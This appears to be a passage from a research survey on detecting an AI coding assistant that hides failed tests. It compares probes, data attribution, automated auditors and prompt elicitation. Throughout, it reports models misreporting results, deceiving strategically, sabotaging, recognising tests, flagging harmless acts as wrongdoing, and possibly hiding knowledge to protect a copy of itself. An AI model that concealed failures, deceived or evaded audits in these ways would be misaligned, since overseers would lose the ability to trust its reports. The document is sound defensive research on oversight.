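An ordinary influence function took 1,161 seconds, about 20 times as long as the plain projection, not counting the compute-intensive calculation of H⁻¹. For 10,000 examples of the same length, the projection would take about ten minutes and the influence function more than three hours.

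The last approximation, the plain projection, leaves out the projection of the model's own answer. Suppose a training response that hides a failure has a projection of 3, and the model's own answer to the same request also has a projection of 3. The plain projection ranks this response high, but the projection difference is zero because the response teaches the model nothing new about concealment. A response with a projection of 2, where the model's own answer has 0, gets a lower plain score but probably has more effect. The model still has to be retrained to check whether the approximations, which take less compute, are accurate enough.

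### What retraining showed

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. They mixed equal parts bad and harmless examples, removed those with the highest scores, and retrained two small models on the rest. Filtering by Concept Influence reduced the bad behaviour most. The plain projection was competitive when the training data resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed completely when it didn't. For example, it couldn't reliably find the incorrect maths solutions that made a model more "evil".

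On real data, the plain projection did best. The researchers trained Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by people. Trained on all the data, the model scored 67 for capability and 2.3 for "evil", both out of 100. Trained on only the 5% of examples that the plain projection ranked safest, it scored 67 and 0.8. This is a good result for a method that needs so little compute, but the model trained on all the data already showed little bad behaviour.

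*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, traces an accidental flaw in OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers published its training data. After a training stage that used 378,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses, the model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, provided they included a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

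Goodfire collected 150 such requests, subtracted the activations of the earlier refusals from those of the new answers, and used the average difference as the probe. For each training pair, the researchers subtracted the activation of the rejected response from that of the preferred one, then ranked the pairs by how closely this difference aligned with the probe. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. The researchers then changed the data, retrained the model and tested it on 120 other requests.

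| Change to the training data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove the data from 4 of the 20 models that wrote the responses | 84% |

Removing the pairs didn't hurt performance on tests of mathematics, instruction following or unnecessary refusals, but swapping them slightly lowered the mathematics score. An LLM judge and a gradient-based method did better than the probe when the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs they tried, but the probe did best with 30,000 pairs.

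Scoring all the data cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with the gradient-based method and $500 with the judge. The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe. To find their 150 requests, the researchers generated 8,000 candidates and sampled 100 answers to each, with and without the formatting instruction, from both versions of the model. If each combination got 100 answers, they sampled 3.2 million answers in total. A company that already has clear examples of the behaviour would avoid most of this expense.

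### When filtering did no better than chance

Rosser and Lee tried the same approach on a wider range of behaviours and mostly failed. They trained OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples and chose seven behaviours that seemed to arise in this training, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of a question and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with probes, an LLM judge, activation differences and a gradient-based method. Removing the top 10% or 25% was usually no better than removing the same number at random, and often worse. Refusal was the only behaviour they could reliably filter out.

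Filtering with the probe seemed to stop the model from mentioning ethical theories, but the retrained model also scored like the untrained one on every other behaviour. Retraining had apparently failed to make it act as an assistant at all, so this step needs checking as well.

A bad ranking may explain the failures, so Rosser and Lee tested the methods on a problem with a known answer. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless ones. Each method then removed 6,000 examples.

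| Method | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| Gradient-based | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activation differences | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |

The probe worked well here, though the judge was better. Filtering by activation differences removed fewer bad examples than the gradient-based method but reduced the behaviour more, so some bad examples probably matter more than others.

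The methods can therefore find the responsible examples when those examples form a distinct group. Most of the other behaviours may have had no such group. When Rosser and Lee removed every bold marker from the training data, the model used bold text as often as before. Training on coding problems alone also produced all the behaviours except refusal, although some were weaker. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of these habits in earlier training as parts of an assistant's character, and that almost any assistant-like data brings them out together.

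This is consistent with Goodfire's success, since the flaw in OLMo 2 also involved refusal. Nobody has tested whether hidden failures behave like refusal or like bold text. If the company removes the examples that score highest for concealment and the behaviour persists, the readout may still have scored them correctly. A control like the financial advice would help distinguish a bad ranking from a habit the assistant learned elsewhere. The company could add known examples of concealment to a small training run and check whether the readout finds them.

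## Eliciting the behaviour with a prompt

Ranking and filtering only work on existing text. Even if its transcripts contain few hidden failures, the company may want to know what the assistant would do in situations that haven't come up yet. It can stage coding tasks in which a test fails and see what the assistant reports. It can also tell the assistant to hide the failure, which is called prompt-conditioned elicitation.

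### Automated auditors

Writing staged tasks by hand is slow, so researchers have language models write them. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that starts from a written description of one behaviour. A model works out what the description covers, then invents scenarios in which the behaviour might appear. It plays the user and simulates any tools while the model under test responds. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and the elicitation rate is the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

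To test Bloom, the researchers gave models system prompts that produced ten quirks, such as flattery, and hid those prompts from the judge. Elicitation rates clearly separated nine of the ten altered models from the ordinary ones. The exception was the self-promoting model, because the ordinary model promoted itself about as often. The best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts.

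Bloom can therefore detect differences between models, but its rates are hard to interpret on their own because nobody knows how common most behaviours are. The rates also depend on which model runs the conversations. One altered model became increasingly cheerful as a conversation went on. It scored about 1 point above the ordinary model when GPT-5 ran the conversations, and about 6 points above it when other models did.

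Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, is more exploratory. A researcher describes a scenario in a few sentences, and an auditor model plans how to test it. The auditor can invent tools, return to an earlier point in the conversation, or write the beginning of the target model's reply. In the pilot, Anthropic ran 111 scenarios on 14 models. Some models tried to report plainly harmless acts as wrongdoing, such as a company putting sugar in candy. This is noticeable in the transcripts but not in an average whistleblowing score.

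Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that Grok 4 repeatedly took actions nobody had asked for and misrepresented them when questioned, a pattern close to the company's problem.

Anthropic has since handed Petri to the nonprofit Meridian Labs and integrated Bloom into Petri. For a coding assistant, the most useful addition is *Dish*, which runs audits inside real coding agents such as Claude Code. In a Dish audit, the assistant has its usual system prompt and edits real files, whereas in an ordinary Petri or Bloom audit another model makes up the test results.

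### Learning which prompts work

An auditor finds more failures if it can learn from the target's replies. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) tested methods that do this on three tasks. With a few thousand queries, their average success rates were 45%, 19% and 77%, while fixed conversations from existing benchmarks exposed few or no failures. So the company can't conclude that the assistant never hides failures just because it passes a fixed set of staged tasks.

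Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained a separate model to write the prompts. They began by collecting the target's responses to ordinary prompts and training the investigator to work backwards from a response to its prompt. Next, the investigator wrote several prompts x for each desired response y, and further training favoured those with a higher

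log p(y | x)

where p is the probability that the target gives to y.

An investigator trained this way often learns a single strategy, such as asking the target to repeat the desired text. Later rounds therefore penalise prompts that earlier investigators would have written, which pushes the new investigator towards other strategies. When the goal is a described behaviour rather than an exact text, the method first searches for a response that fits the description, then for a prompt that produces it.

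The investigators succeeded on every request in a subset of AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and elicited hallucinations 85% of the time. But the repetition trick shows that a success rate isn't enough, because an assistant that writes "All tests pass" when asked to repeat the sentence hasn't hidden anything.

### Mixing two next-token distributions

*BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) changes both the messages the target receives and how its reply is sampled. Its method, LogitTilt, runs the same model twice for each token, once on the ordinary conversation and once with an added instruction to show the behaviour. The run with the instruction also starts from a short opening phrase that makes refusal less likely. Neither the instruction nor the phrase appears in the finished transcript.

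If p is the ordinary probability of a token and q its probability under the instruction, LogitTilt gives the token the score

z = log p + β log q

and applies the softmax function to these scores. This makes each token's probability proportional to p × qᵝ. With β = 0, the model writes as usual, and a larger β gives the instruction more weight.

Suppose a test has failed and the assistant's report can begin with one of only three words. "One" begins an honest report, "All" begins the false report "All tests pass", and "Shh" begins a theatrical confession that the assistant is keeping a secret. The probabilities in this example are invented.

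| First word | Ordinary | Instructed | LogitTilt, β = 1 | LogitTilt, β = 2 | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "One" | 95% | 5% | 68% | 19% | 50% |
| "All" | 4.9% | 45% | 31% | 79% | 25% |
| "Shh" | 0.1% | 50% | 0.7% | 2% | 25% |

A plain average of the two distributions would produce the theatrical report a quarter of the time, although the ordinary assistant almost never writes it. Multiplying the probabilities favours words that are plausible under both, so "All" gains much more than "Shh". LogitTilt also excludes any token that the ordinary model gives a probability below 1 in 10,000, unless that would exclude every token.

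The full method, WILT, combines LogitTilt with an auditor that revises its messages after seeing how earlier attempts scored. The next table gives results for one behaviour, encouraging self-harm, on the small model Qwen3.5-4B. "Presence" is the judge's score averaged over 100 scenarios and converted to a percentage, so a presence of 51% does not mean half the conversations showed the behaviour. "Token probability" is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the ordinary model gives to the reply's tokens.

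| Method | Presence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary attempt | 23.5% | 26.8% |
| Best of several ordinary attempts | 51.0% | 27.5% |
| Revised messages only | 66.2% | 27.6% |
| Instructed copy only | 99.0% | 13.4% |
| LogitTilt | 99.5% | 37.1% |
| WILT | 100.0% | 40.0% |

LogitTilt and WILT used the same computing time as taking the best of several ordinary attempts. The instructed copy did almost as well as LogitTilt on presence, so the benefit of mixing is text closer to what the model would ordinarily write. Part of the gain in token probability is a side effect of multiplying, which favours tokens that were already likely. When Skapars and Manino offset this by making sampling more random, presence was still 97.6%. A different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored LogitTilt's transcripts at 96.0% and the ordinary ones at 44.3%, so the advantage doesn't depend on the original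 judge.

WILT beat the best of several ordinary attempts in 30 of 32 combinations of four models and eight behaviours. The behaviour most like a hidden failure was strategic deception, in which a model knowingly asserts something false to advance a goal. WILT raised its presence from 68% to 97% on Qwen3.5-4B and from 86% to 98% on Llama-3.2-3B, but lowered it from 73% to 70% on Gemma-4-E4B. All four models are small, so the results may not hold for a model large enough to serve as the company's assistant.

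### Scoring a finished output with an instruction

The company can also use an instruction to score reports that the assistant has already written. It runs the model over the report once with an instruction to conceal failures and once without it, and generates nothing. If s is the instruction, c the conversation before the report and r the report, the score is

Δ = log p(r | s, c) − log p(r | c)

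A positive score means the instruction makes the report more likely. The subtraction matters because some reports are likely or unlikely for reasons unrelated to concealment, such as their length.

Here are two invented reports on the same failed test, each treated as three tokens.

| Report | Token probabilities without the instruction | With the instruction | Change in the report's probability | Δ |
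|---|---|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass" | 0.05, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.9, 0.96 | 12 times as likely | 2.48 |
| "One test fails" | 0.4, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.04, 0.9, 0.4 | One-twentieth as likely | −3.00 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the tokens that determine whether a report claims success or failure. "Tests" and "test" add nothing, because the instruction doesn't change their probabilities. If every test in the log had passed, "All tests pass" would be likely with or without the instruction, and its score would be close to zero. The same words can therefore score differently depending on the log, which is what the company needs.

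In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) use this score to choose training data, a method they call logit-linear selection. Their data are pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, so they score each pair by subtracting the rejected response's score from the preferred one's. If the false report were the preferred response in the example, the pair would score 2.48 − (−3.00) = 5.48.

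They also explain why the score resembles a projection. They assume that a model's log-probabilities are approximately inner products,

log p(r | s, c) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(c, r)

where φ turns the instruction into a vector and ψ does the same for the conversation and the response. Writing ∅ for no instruction and subtracting gives

Δ ≈ (φ(s) − φ(∅)) · ψ(c, r)

This is the inner product of a vector for the text with a fixed direction for the behaviour, like a probe's score, but the direction comes from an instruction instead of labelled examples or a word list. The vectors come from factoring a very large table of log-probabilities, not from activations. The table's rows are instructions, and its columns are conversations with their responses. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes with the same title, report that vectors of about 10,000 entries capture much of this table's structure. They point out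 that the assumption is stronger than the usual claim that models represent individual concepts as directions, because it covers whole responses.

Training experiments show that the score can identify pairs that teach a model the behaviour. Aden-Ali and colleagues scored pairs with an instruction to answer in Spanish. The data contained no Spanish, but a model trained on the highest-scoring pairs answered in Spanish. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used a 1-billion-parameter model to select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs for sycophancy or misalignment. Training on them increased the chosen trait in that model and in four unrelated ones, compared with training on random pairs.

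These results are less encouraging for a detector, because the selected pairs appear unrelated to the instruction and the effect comes from adding up many small positive scores. A positive score on one report is therefore weak evidence that it shows the behaviour. Neither experiment measured how many individual outputs the score would flag correctly, so the company would have to test it on labelled transcripts, as it would test a probe.

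### Where the likelihood score can fail

The likelihood score has an upper limit, unlike a projection onto activations. Since no probability can exceed 1, Δ can be at most −log p(r | c). If the assistant already writes "All tests pass" after 90% of failures, the score for that report can't exceed 0.11, however strongly the instruction favours concealment. In the invented example above, the false report was rare and scored 2.48. The score is therefore least sensitive when the assistant normally hides failures.

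The company could avoid this problem by comparing an instruction to conceal failures with an instruction to report them. If "All tests pass" has a probability of 0.9 under the first instruction and 0.09 under the second, the score is log 10, or about 2.3. This works only if the assistant obeys the instruction to report failures.

An instruction can also affect more than the behaviour. If the assistant writes shorter reports when told to conceal failures, short honest reports will score higher too. Scoring the same transcripts with an instruction to be brief would help reveal this problem. It serves as a control, like the directions for unrelated words in the logit lens.

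Hu and colleagues adjust their scores for length so that long responses don't dominate. Dividing a score by the number of tokens would dilute the effect of one false sentence in a long report, as averaging a probe's token scores does. The company would again do better to score only the sentences about the tests.

The method needs two scoring passes, or one if the company saved the ordinary probabilities while the assistant was writing. Either way, a probe needs one fewer pass.

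### Ease of elicitation is not frequency

Skapars and Manino measured how many ordinary replies it takes to match one reply sampled with LogitTilt. For each of 100 inputs, they kept drawing ordinary replies and recorded the best score so far. The average of these best scores matched LogitTilt's in all six combinations of model and behaviour they tried, but it took between 11 and 898 replies per input, with a median of 48.5.

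The gain from steering and the ordinary score both predicted poorly how many ordinary replies it took to match LogitTilt. On Qwen3.5-4B, LogitTilt raised the score by 48 points for political bias and 44 points for encouraging self-harm, but matching it took 63 ordinary replies for political bias and 898 for self-harm. The ordinary score for political bias was 28% on Qwen and 27% on Gemma-4-E4B, but matching LogitTilt took 491 replies on Gemma. To estimate a frequency from elicited samples, the company would have to reweight them, as in importance sampling.

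The choice of scenarios affects the rate too. Suppose the assistant hides one failure in ten when the user can't see the log, and never when the user can. The measured rate is then 5% if the log is out of sight in half of the staged tasks and 10% if it is out of sight in all of them, although the assistant is the same. The share of scenarios that could bring out a given behaviour is largely arbitrary, so Anthropic treats Petri's scores as meaningful mainly for comparing models.

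### Instructed and spontaneous behaviour

If an assistant hides a failure when told to, that doesn't show it would do so unprompted. One of Bloom's own tests uses a system prompt with an instruction to secretly sabotage a task. Gupta and colleagues describe this test as measuring the model's ability to sabotage, not its motivation.

In BLOOM-WILT, the judge lowers the score if the auditor's messages contain a direct request for the behaviour. But LogitTilt's instruction isn't in the transcript, so the judge can't account for it. Skapars and Manino rely instead on the ordinary model's token probabilities. In their main experiment, these were at least as high for LogitTilt's replies as for ordinary replies.

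This guarantee is weaker than it seems because an average can hide one very unlikely token. Suppose a reply has 250 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5. Replacing one decisive token with an alternative that has a probability of 0.001 makes the whole reply 500 times less likely, but lowers the geometric mean only from 0.5 to 0.488. A report could therefore seem natural on average even though the assistant would almost never begin it with "All". Ordinary replies also contain very unlikely tokens by chance, but LogitTilt picks them because they lead towards the behaviour.

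Ordinary sampling eventually reached the same scores, which is better evidence that these models can produce the behaviours without the instruction. But the sampled replies differed from LogitTilt's, so this result doesn't show how likely any particular steered reply is.

### When the model recognises a test or refuses

A staged task can also make the assistant look better than it is if the assistant recognises that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised the test in the blackmail scenario, and four of the 16 models in Bloom's comparison repeatedly wrote that they seemed to be in an evaluation.

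For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote its scenarios and added a classifier that makes the auditor revise implausible messages. On Claude models, the two changes reduced stated recognition of a test by a median of 47.3%. That figure doesn't show how often the models still recognised a test without saying so. The changes also led several models to take fewer actions on their own initiative. Anthropic's transcripts suggest that some models missed the opportunity to misbehave because the more realistic scenarios surrounded it with routine material. A low rate of misconduct can therefore mean that the model behaved well, that it recognised the test or that it overlooked the opportunity. The company can rule out the last explanation by checking that the failed test was in the assistant's context when it wrote the report.

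Refusal causes a different problem for methods that use an instruction. If the assistant refuses an instruction to conceal failures, its probabilities will be similar with and without that instruction. LogitTilt then changes little, and the likelihood score stays near zero even for a report that does hide a failure. This may be why no method raised the presence of self-harm encouragement above 50% on Gemma-4-E4B.

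Refusal probably isn't the whole explanation. One of the eight behaviours was a harmless quirk, bringing up goblins in unrelated conversations, which a model has little reason to refuse. On Gemma, WILT raised its presence only from 11% to 12%, compared with a rise from 11–13% to 85–96% on the other three models. Removing refusal isn't a reliable fix either. When Skapars and Manino took the instructed probabilities from a version of Qwen3.5-4B without its refusal direction, presence fell from 99.5% to 58.8%.

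### What elicited examples are good for

Despite these problems, elicitation can give the company a complete example of the assistant hiding a failure, which a score can't. For every combination of model and behaviour, WILT found several transcripts with the judge's highest score, even where the average score stayed low. Developers can read such a transcript to see what led to the behaviour, change the conversation to test their explanation, and use the transcript to train the model not to behave that way. One example is enough to show that the behaviour is possible, provided the instruction wasn't its main cause.

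The company could also use elicited transcripts as positive examples for a probe. LogitTilt has an advantage here over paired honest and deceptive instructions because its instruction isn't part of the finished transcript. A scoring pass over that transcript therefore collects activations that the instruction hasn't affected. The concealment may still be more obvious than in ordinary work, so the probe would need testing on natural cases.

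Another advantage is that none of these methods needs the model's activations. Bloom and Petri need only chat access, so the company could use them on an assistant it rents from a vendor. LogitTilt and the likelihood score also need token probabilities, which a text-only service doesn't provide.

Audits built around such tools have worked on models with known flaws. In Anthropic's *AuditBench*, which contains 56 models with hidden behaviours, tools that generate varied prompts for the target were the most effective overall. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs were not trained to hide their sabotage, so a model that behaves well whenever it suspects an audit would be harder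 to catch.

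## Choosing between a readout and a prompt

Researchers test whether readouts or prompts reveal more by hiding behaviours in models and having a language-model agent look for them. Some agents can only chat with the model, while others also get readings of its activations. The results conflict, apparently because the models were trained differently and some agents could prompt them better than others.

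### Reading what fine-tuning changed

Readings did best in a study by Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They compared fine-tuned models with the originals. Both versions read the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts, which had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each position j, the researchers averaged the difference between the activations at a middle layer:

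δⱼ = average of (h_tuned,ⱼ − h_original,ⱼ)

Both models read the same text, so its content largely cancels out. What remains is whatever fine-tuning added to every text.

They read δ in three ways. The logit lens shows which words δ favours. Patchscope inserts δ into a prompt with a pattern of repeated words and records which word the model writes next. They also steer the fine-tuned model with δ while it answers ordinary requests. For a model trained on false facts about baking, Patchscope returned "Culinary", and the steered model answered a request for a joke with a cake recipe.

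An agent with these readings and five prompts identified the broad training objective of 91% of 33 models. The best agent without the readings identified 39% with 50 prompts. With the readings and no prompts, the agent identified 82%.

Narrow fine-tuning probably makes the method look more effective than it would be on other models. When all the training texts share a subject, a model can lower its training loss by representing that subject on every input. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's component along δ with the original model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning texts got worse in all three models they tried, and predictions on unrelated text improved in two.

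Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the traces substantially. With equal amounts of each, no agent's descriptions of the objective averaged more than 2 out of 5. Some of the models also learned the false facts less well, which may explain part of the drop. Ordinary chat training left few or no traces.

A coding assistant learns from many kinds of tasks, so the company shouldn't expect "hiding" to stand out in such a comparison. The method is more promising if the company itself fine-tuned the assistant on a narrow set of reports and kept the weights from before and after.

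### Where prompting did better

Anthropic's *AuditBench* supports the opposite conclusion. Each of its models has one of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, and most deny it when asked. An agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. The most effective tools, which generate varied prompts, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

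Sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many candidate features, added little, as did the logit lens. Tools that used activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. They lowered the average by 3 to 4 points on models with the stronger kind.

Two differences between the experiments may explain the conflict. Minder and colleagues' prompting agents had no tool for generating varied prompts, and *AuditBench* applied the lens to the altered model's activations on 50 generic prompts without subtracting the original model's.

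One of the *AuditBench* models writes code that passes specific tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder gave the agents a useful clue by showing features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but they then asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. The right evidence in a readout therefore helps only if someone turns it into a hypothesis and tests it.

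Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, point out another problem with such comparisons. If a model will explain its behaviour when asked, a tool that reads activations may get credit for finding something a prompt would have revealed. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. In one scenario, a model might violate a safety policy only when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Some models learned to give a true explanation of their rule, some a false one, and some none.

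An agent saw ten decisions by each model, sometimes with extra information, and predicted the rest. The table gives its accuracy.

| Extra information | No explanation learned | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Gradient-based attribution | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

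Asking the model worked best when it was truthful, but was slightly worse than using no method when it wasn't. The attribution method, which estimates how much each input contributed to the decision, helped in every case. The logit lens never helped reliably. Its scores depended mostly on which input they described and hardly at all on whether that input affected the decision. The word "failed" has the same weakness in the company's transcripts. The comparison didn't include a probe trained on labelled examples, which might have done better.

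Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any reading can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

Here I is the information the reading adds about the model's decision once the observed decisions, the explanation and the new input are known. If I is 0.02 (in natural units), the reading improves the best possible predictor by at most 10 percentage points. By the same reasoning, a judge that read the company's transcripts perfectly could gain little from activations, because the log already shows whether a report is false. Actual judges make mistakes, so a readout could still help them.

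*AuditBench* and *Pando* suggest trying prompts first, especially on a model that describes what it is doing. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), agents using only prompts succeeded more often on models that stated their hidden bias more often (correlation 0.79). The study recommends testing activation tools together with prompts, since anyone with access to activations can also read the model's output.

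### A readout needs the right input

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) show how much a reading depends on the text the model is processing. One of their fine-tuned models added poisonous ingredients to fish recipes but gave safe recipes for everything else. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at the end of each prompt, applied the logit lens to the average difference, and counted how many of the top 100 words were about poison or fish recipes.

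They found none on neutral prompts and ten on prompts from the fine-tuning data. The list included harmless words such as "seafood" and "recipe", so the ten may not all refer to poison, but subtracting the original model should have removed most of the topic's effect.

A readout therefore works without instructing the model to misbehave, but it can detect only what the model computes on the text it is given. Suppose the assistant hides failures only when a user mentions a deadline. If no transcript mentions one, every score may be low, and the company will not learn that deadlines trigger the behaviour. Staged tasks can supply the missing situation if someone thinks of it or an automated auditor finds it.

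Some behaviours do show up in unrelated text. Another of Kutsyk and Zieliński's models had learned to answer questions about numbers with the names of former German cities, and began to bring up German nationalism. On neutral prompts, the lens showed 12 words connected with Germany. Suspicious words on neutral text are therefore worth following up, but their absence is weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour.

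Kutsyk and Zieliński's main method combines a direction with a prompt. The direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on the fine-tuning prompts and on ordinary prompts. They train a small set of added weights so that the model's activations point along this direction while it answers general questions about itself. Another training term keeps the model describing the behaviour instead of performing it.

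When the new method gave five answers to each question, at least one described the right behaviour for 66% of questions, averaged over eight models. An earlier method, which trains one set of weights for use on many models, reached 39%. The new method invented a behaviour in 29% of all answers, compared with 59% for the earlier one, but it needs the model's fine-tuning data.

Even reports that described the behaviour correctly often gave the wrong trigger. For example, an assistant might truthfully report that it leaves out failures but wrongly say that it does so for beginners. The company would still have to find the actual trigger by varying its staged tasks.

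### Asking a question before probing

A prompt can also help a probe without asking for the behaviour. For example, Tillman and Mossing's probe reads the last token after a question about the passage. Using a version of GPT-4o, they compared this prompted probe with an ordinary one and with the model's preference for "Yes" or "No".

The prompted probe beat the ordinary one, most clearly when there were few labelled examples. The question in the prompt probably makes the model gather the relevant information at the last token, so the probe has less to learn. The prompted probe also did at least as well as the ordinary one when trained on English passages and tested on other languages, and when trained on conversations and tested on single passages.

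With enough labels, every kind of probe could beat the model's answer. The probes' advantage was especially large for detecting the model's own factual errors. Combining the answer with the prompted probe's score barely improved on the better of the two. The comparison probably understates how well asking the model can work, because the researchers put little effort into wording the question and didn't let the model reason before answering.

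The drawback is extra computation, since their method reformats the conversation as a passage and can't reuse the activations from when the model wrote the text. Placing the question only at the end saves most of this computation when there are several behaviours to check, and it lost little accuracy. Suppose a transcript has 20,000 tokens and there are five questions of 40 tokens each. If each question also has to come before the transcript, the model processes the transcript five times, for a total of more than 100,000 tokens. If the questions come only at the end, the model processes the transcript once and then each question, for a total of 20,200 tokens.

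The question also changes what the model computes. Tillman and Mossing warn that a model might treat it as a cue to protect another copy of itself by hiding what it knows. They saw no sign of this in their tests, but they didn't test a model with a strong incentive to deceive. An ordinary probe doesn't give this cue because it doesn't ask the model anything.

For the hidden test failure, the company could ask the model, "Does the report leave out a failed test?" It could start with the model's answer, add a probe once it has labels, and use the ordinary probe when there are too many transcripts to process again.

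### Descriptions of behaviour nobody named

Probes, word lists and questions like this one require someone to name the behaviour first. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a model to describe an activation in ordinary words without telling it which behaviour to look for. A second model receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the original and ĥ the rebuilt version, training lowers the average of

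‖h − ĥ‖²

The idea is that the second model can rebuild an activation only if the description contains much of what the activation encodes. After training, the autoencoders explained 60–80% of the variance in activations. Both models are first trained on summaries written by Claude, which keeps the descriptions readable. The error measure does not reward a description for being true.

They also examined the case in which Claude Opus 4.6 replaced a tool's wrong result with the right one without mentioning it. The Jacobian lens had shown "hiding" before the tool returned anything, but the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned deception only at the misreported answer. The descriptions also suggested that Claude relied on an answer it had worked out beforehand, and a separate causal analysis supported this.

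Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that Claude noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. The company could look for a similar pattern in its own cases, because an assistant that expected the tests to pass and ignored the result needs a different fix from one that set out to hide the failure.

The descriptions often contain false details, such as quotations that aren't in the text. Broad themes are more reliable, as are claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens. But the researchers could check only claims about the text, so nobody knows whether the same is true of claims about what the model intends.

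The method has helped to find a cause that nobody supplied. The researchers audited a model that secretly exploited the biases of the systems that had scored it, as one model in the lens experiments did. Agents with an autoencoder could identify this aim without access to the training data, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The choice of layer mattered, because descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the aim behind them.

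This method takes too much compute for routine use. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 200-token report means generating about 100,000 tokens. The main stage of training, for a model with 27 billion parameters, took a day and a half on 16 GPUs. The method is best kept for a few confirmed cases that the company can't explain.

### The three approaches side by side

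The table compares an ordinary readout, elicitation and an LLM judge.

| | Readout | Elicitation | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Model weights, ideally those of the model that wrote the text | Chat access; some methods also need token probabilities | The transcript |
| Labels | Some to train a probe; a few to check a word list | None to start, but someone must grade the results | None to start; a sample to check accuracy |
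| Cost per output | Almost nothing with saved activations, otherwise one scoring pass | One or more new conversations | One reading of the transcript and a written verdict |
| Need for a trigger | The scored text must contain it | The staged task must contain it, but an auditor can search for it | The transcript must contain it |
| Disturbance of the model | None | New situations, and sometimes instructions or altered sampling | None |
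| What a positive result proves | The activations resemble those of known cases, or favour the chosen words | The model can show the behaviour under those conditions | The text appears to fit the description |
| Typical error | Detecting a confound | Mistaking instructed behaviour for spontaneous behaviour, or missing it because the model recognises a test | Overlooking evidence in a long log, or inferring a motive the text doesn't show |

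A positive result from any of these methods does not prove that the assistant meant to deceive. The methods fail in different ways, so agreement between two of them is stronger evidence than a very high score from one, unless both depend on the same misleading text.

### An order of steps for the company

The company could begin with the methods that need the least preparation and let each result decide what comes next.

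1. Select the transcripts in which a test failed and check which situations they cover. If an important one is missing, such as users who can't see the log, go to step 5 for that situation, because no score on the existing transcripts can settle it.

2. Have people label a random sample of these transcripts, and run an LLM judge on the same sample. If the judge finds nearly all the cases with few false alarms, and the company can afford to run it on everything, a readout is unnecessary. If the sample contains no cases, the behaviour may be too rare to study this way, so look for positives by running the judge on the remaining transcripts.

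3. If the weights are available, train a probe on the confirmed cases and on honest failure reports, then test it on new projects. If it flags honest reports, collect better-matched examples before using it. If it does no better than a classifier that reads only the text, use whichever needs less computation. A company that rents its assistant can try a probe on another model's activations, or keep using the judge.

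4. Rank all the transcripts by score, with some known cases that the probe hasn't seen mixed in. Read those at the top and a random sample of the rest. If the known cases rank low, the probe doesn't work on this material. If they rank high but the top contains no new cases, the behaviour is probably rare. If the random sample contains hidden failures, the probe is missing a kind of concealment, so return to step 3 with those examples.

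5. Stage coding tasks that vary who can see the log, how urgent the work is and what the user asks for. Begin without any instruction to conceal, and score the results with both the judge and the probe. If the assistant hides failures in a situation the archive lacks, watch for that situation in new transcripts. If it seems to recognise the tasks as tests, make them more realistic before taking comfort from a low rate. If nothing appears, try LogitTilt or a direct instruction, but count a success only as proof that the assistant can do it.

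6. Investigate a few confirmed cases with the lens or an autoencoder, then rerun those tasks with the log visible to the user. If the assistant still leaves out the failure, look for a habit or a problem with how it handles test output before treating the omission as concealment.

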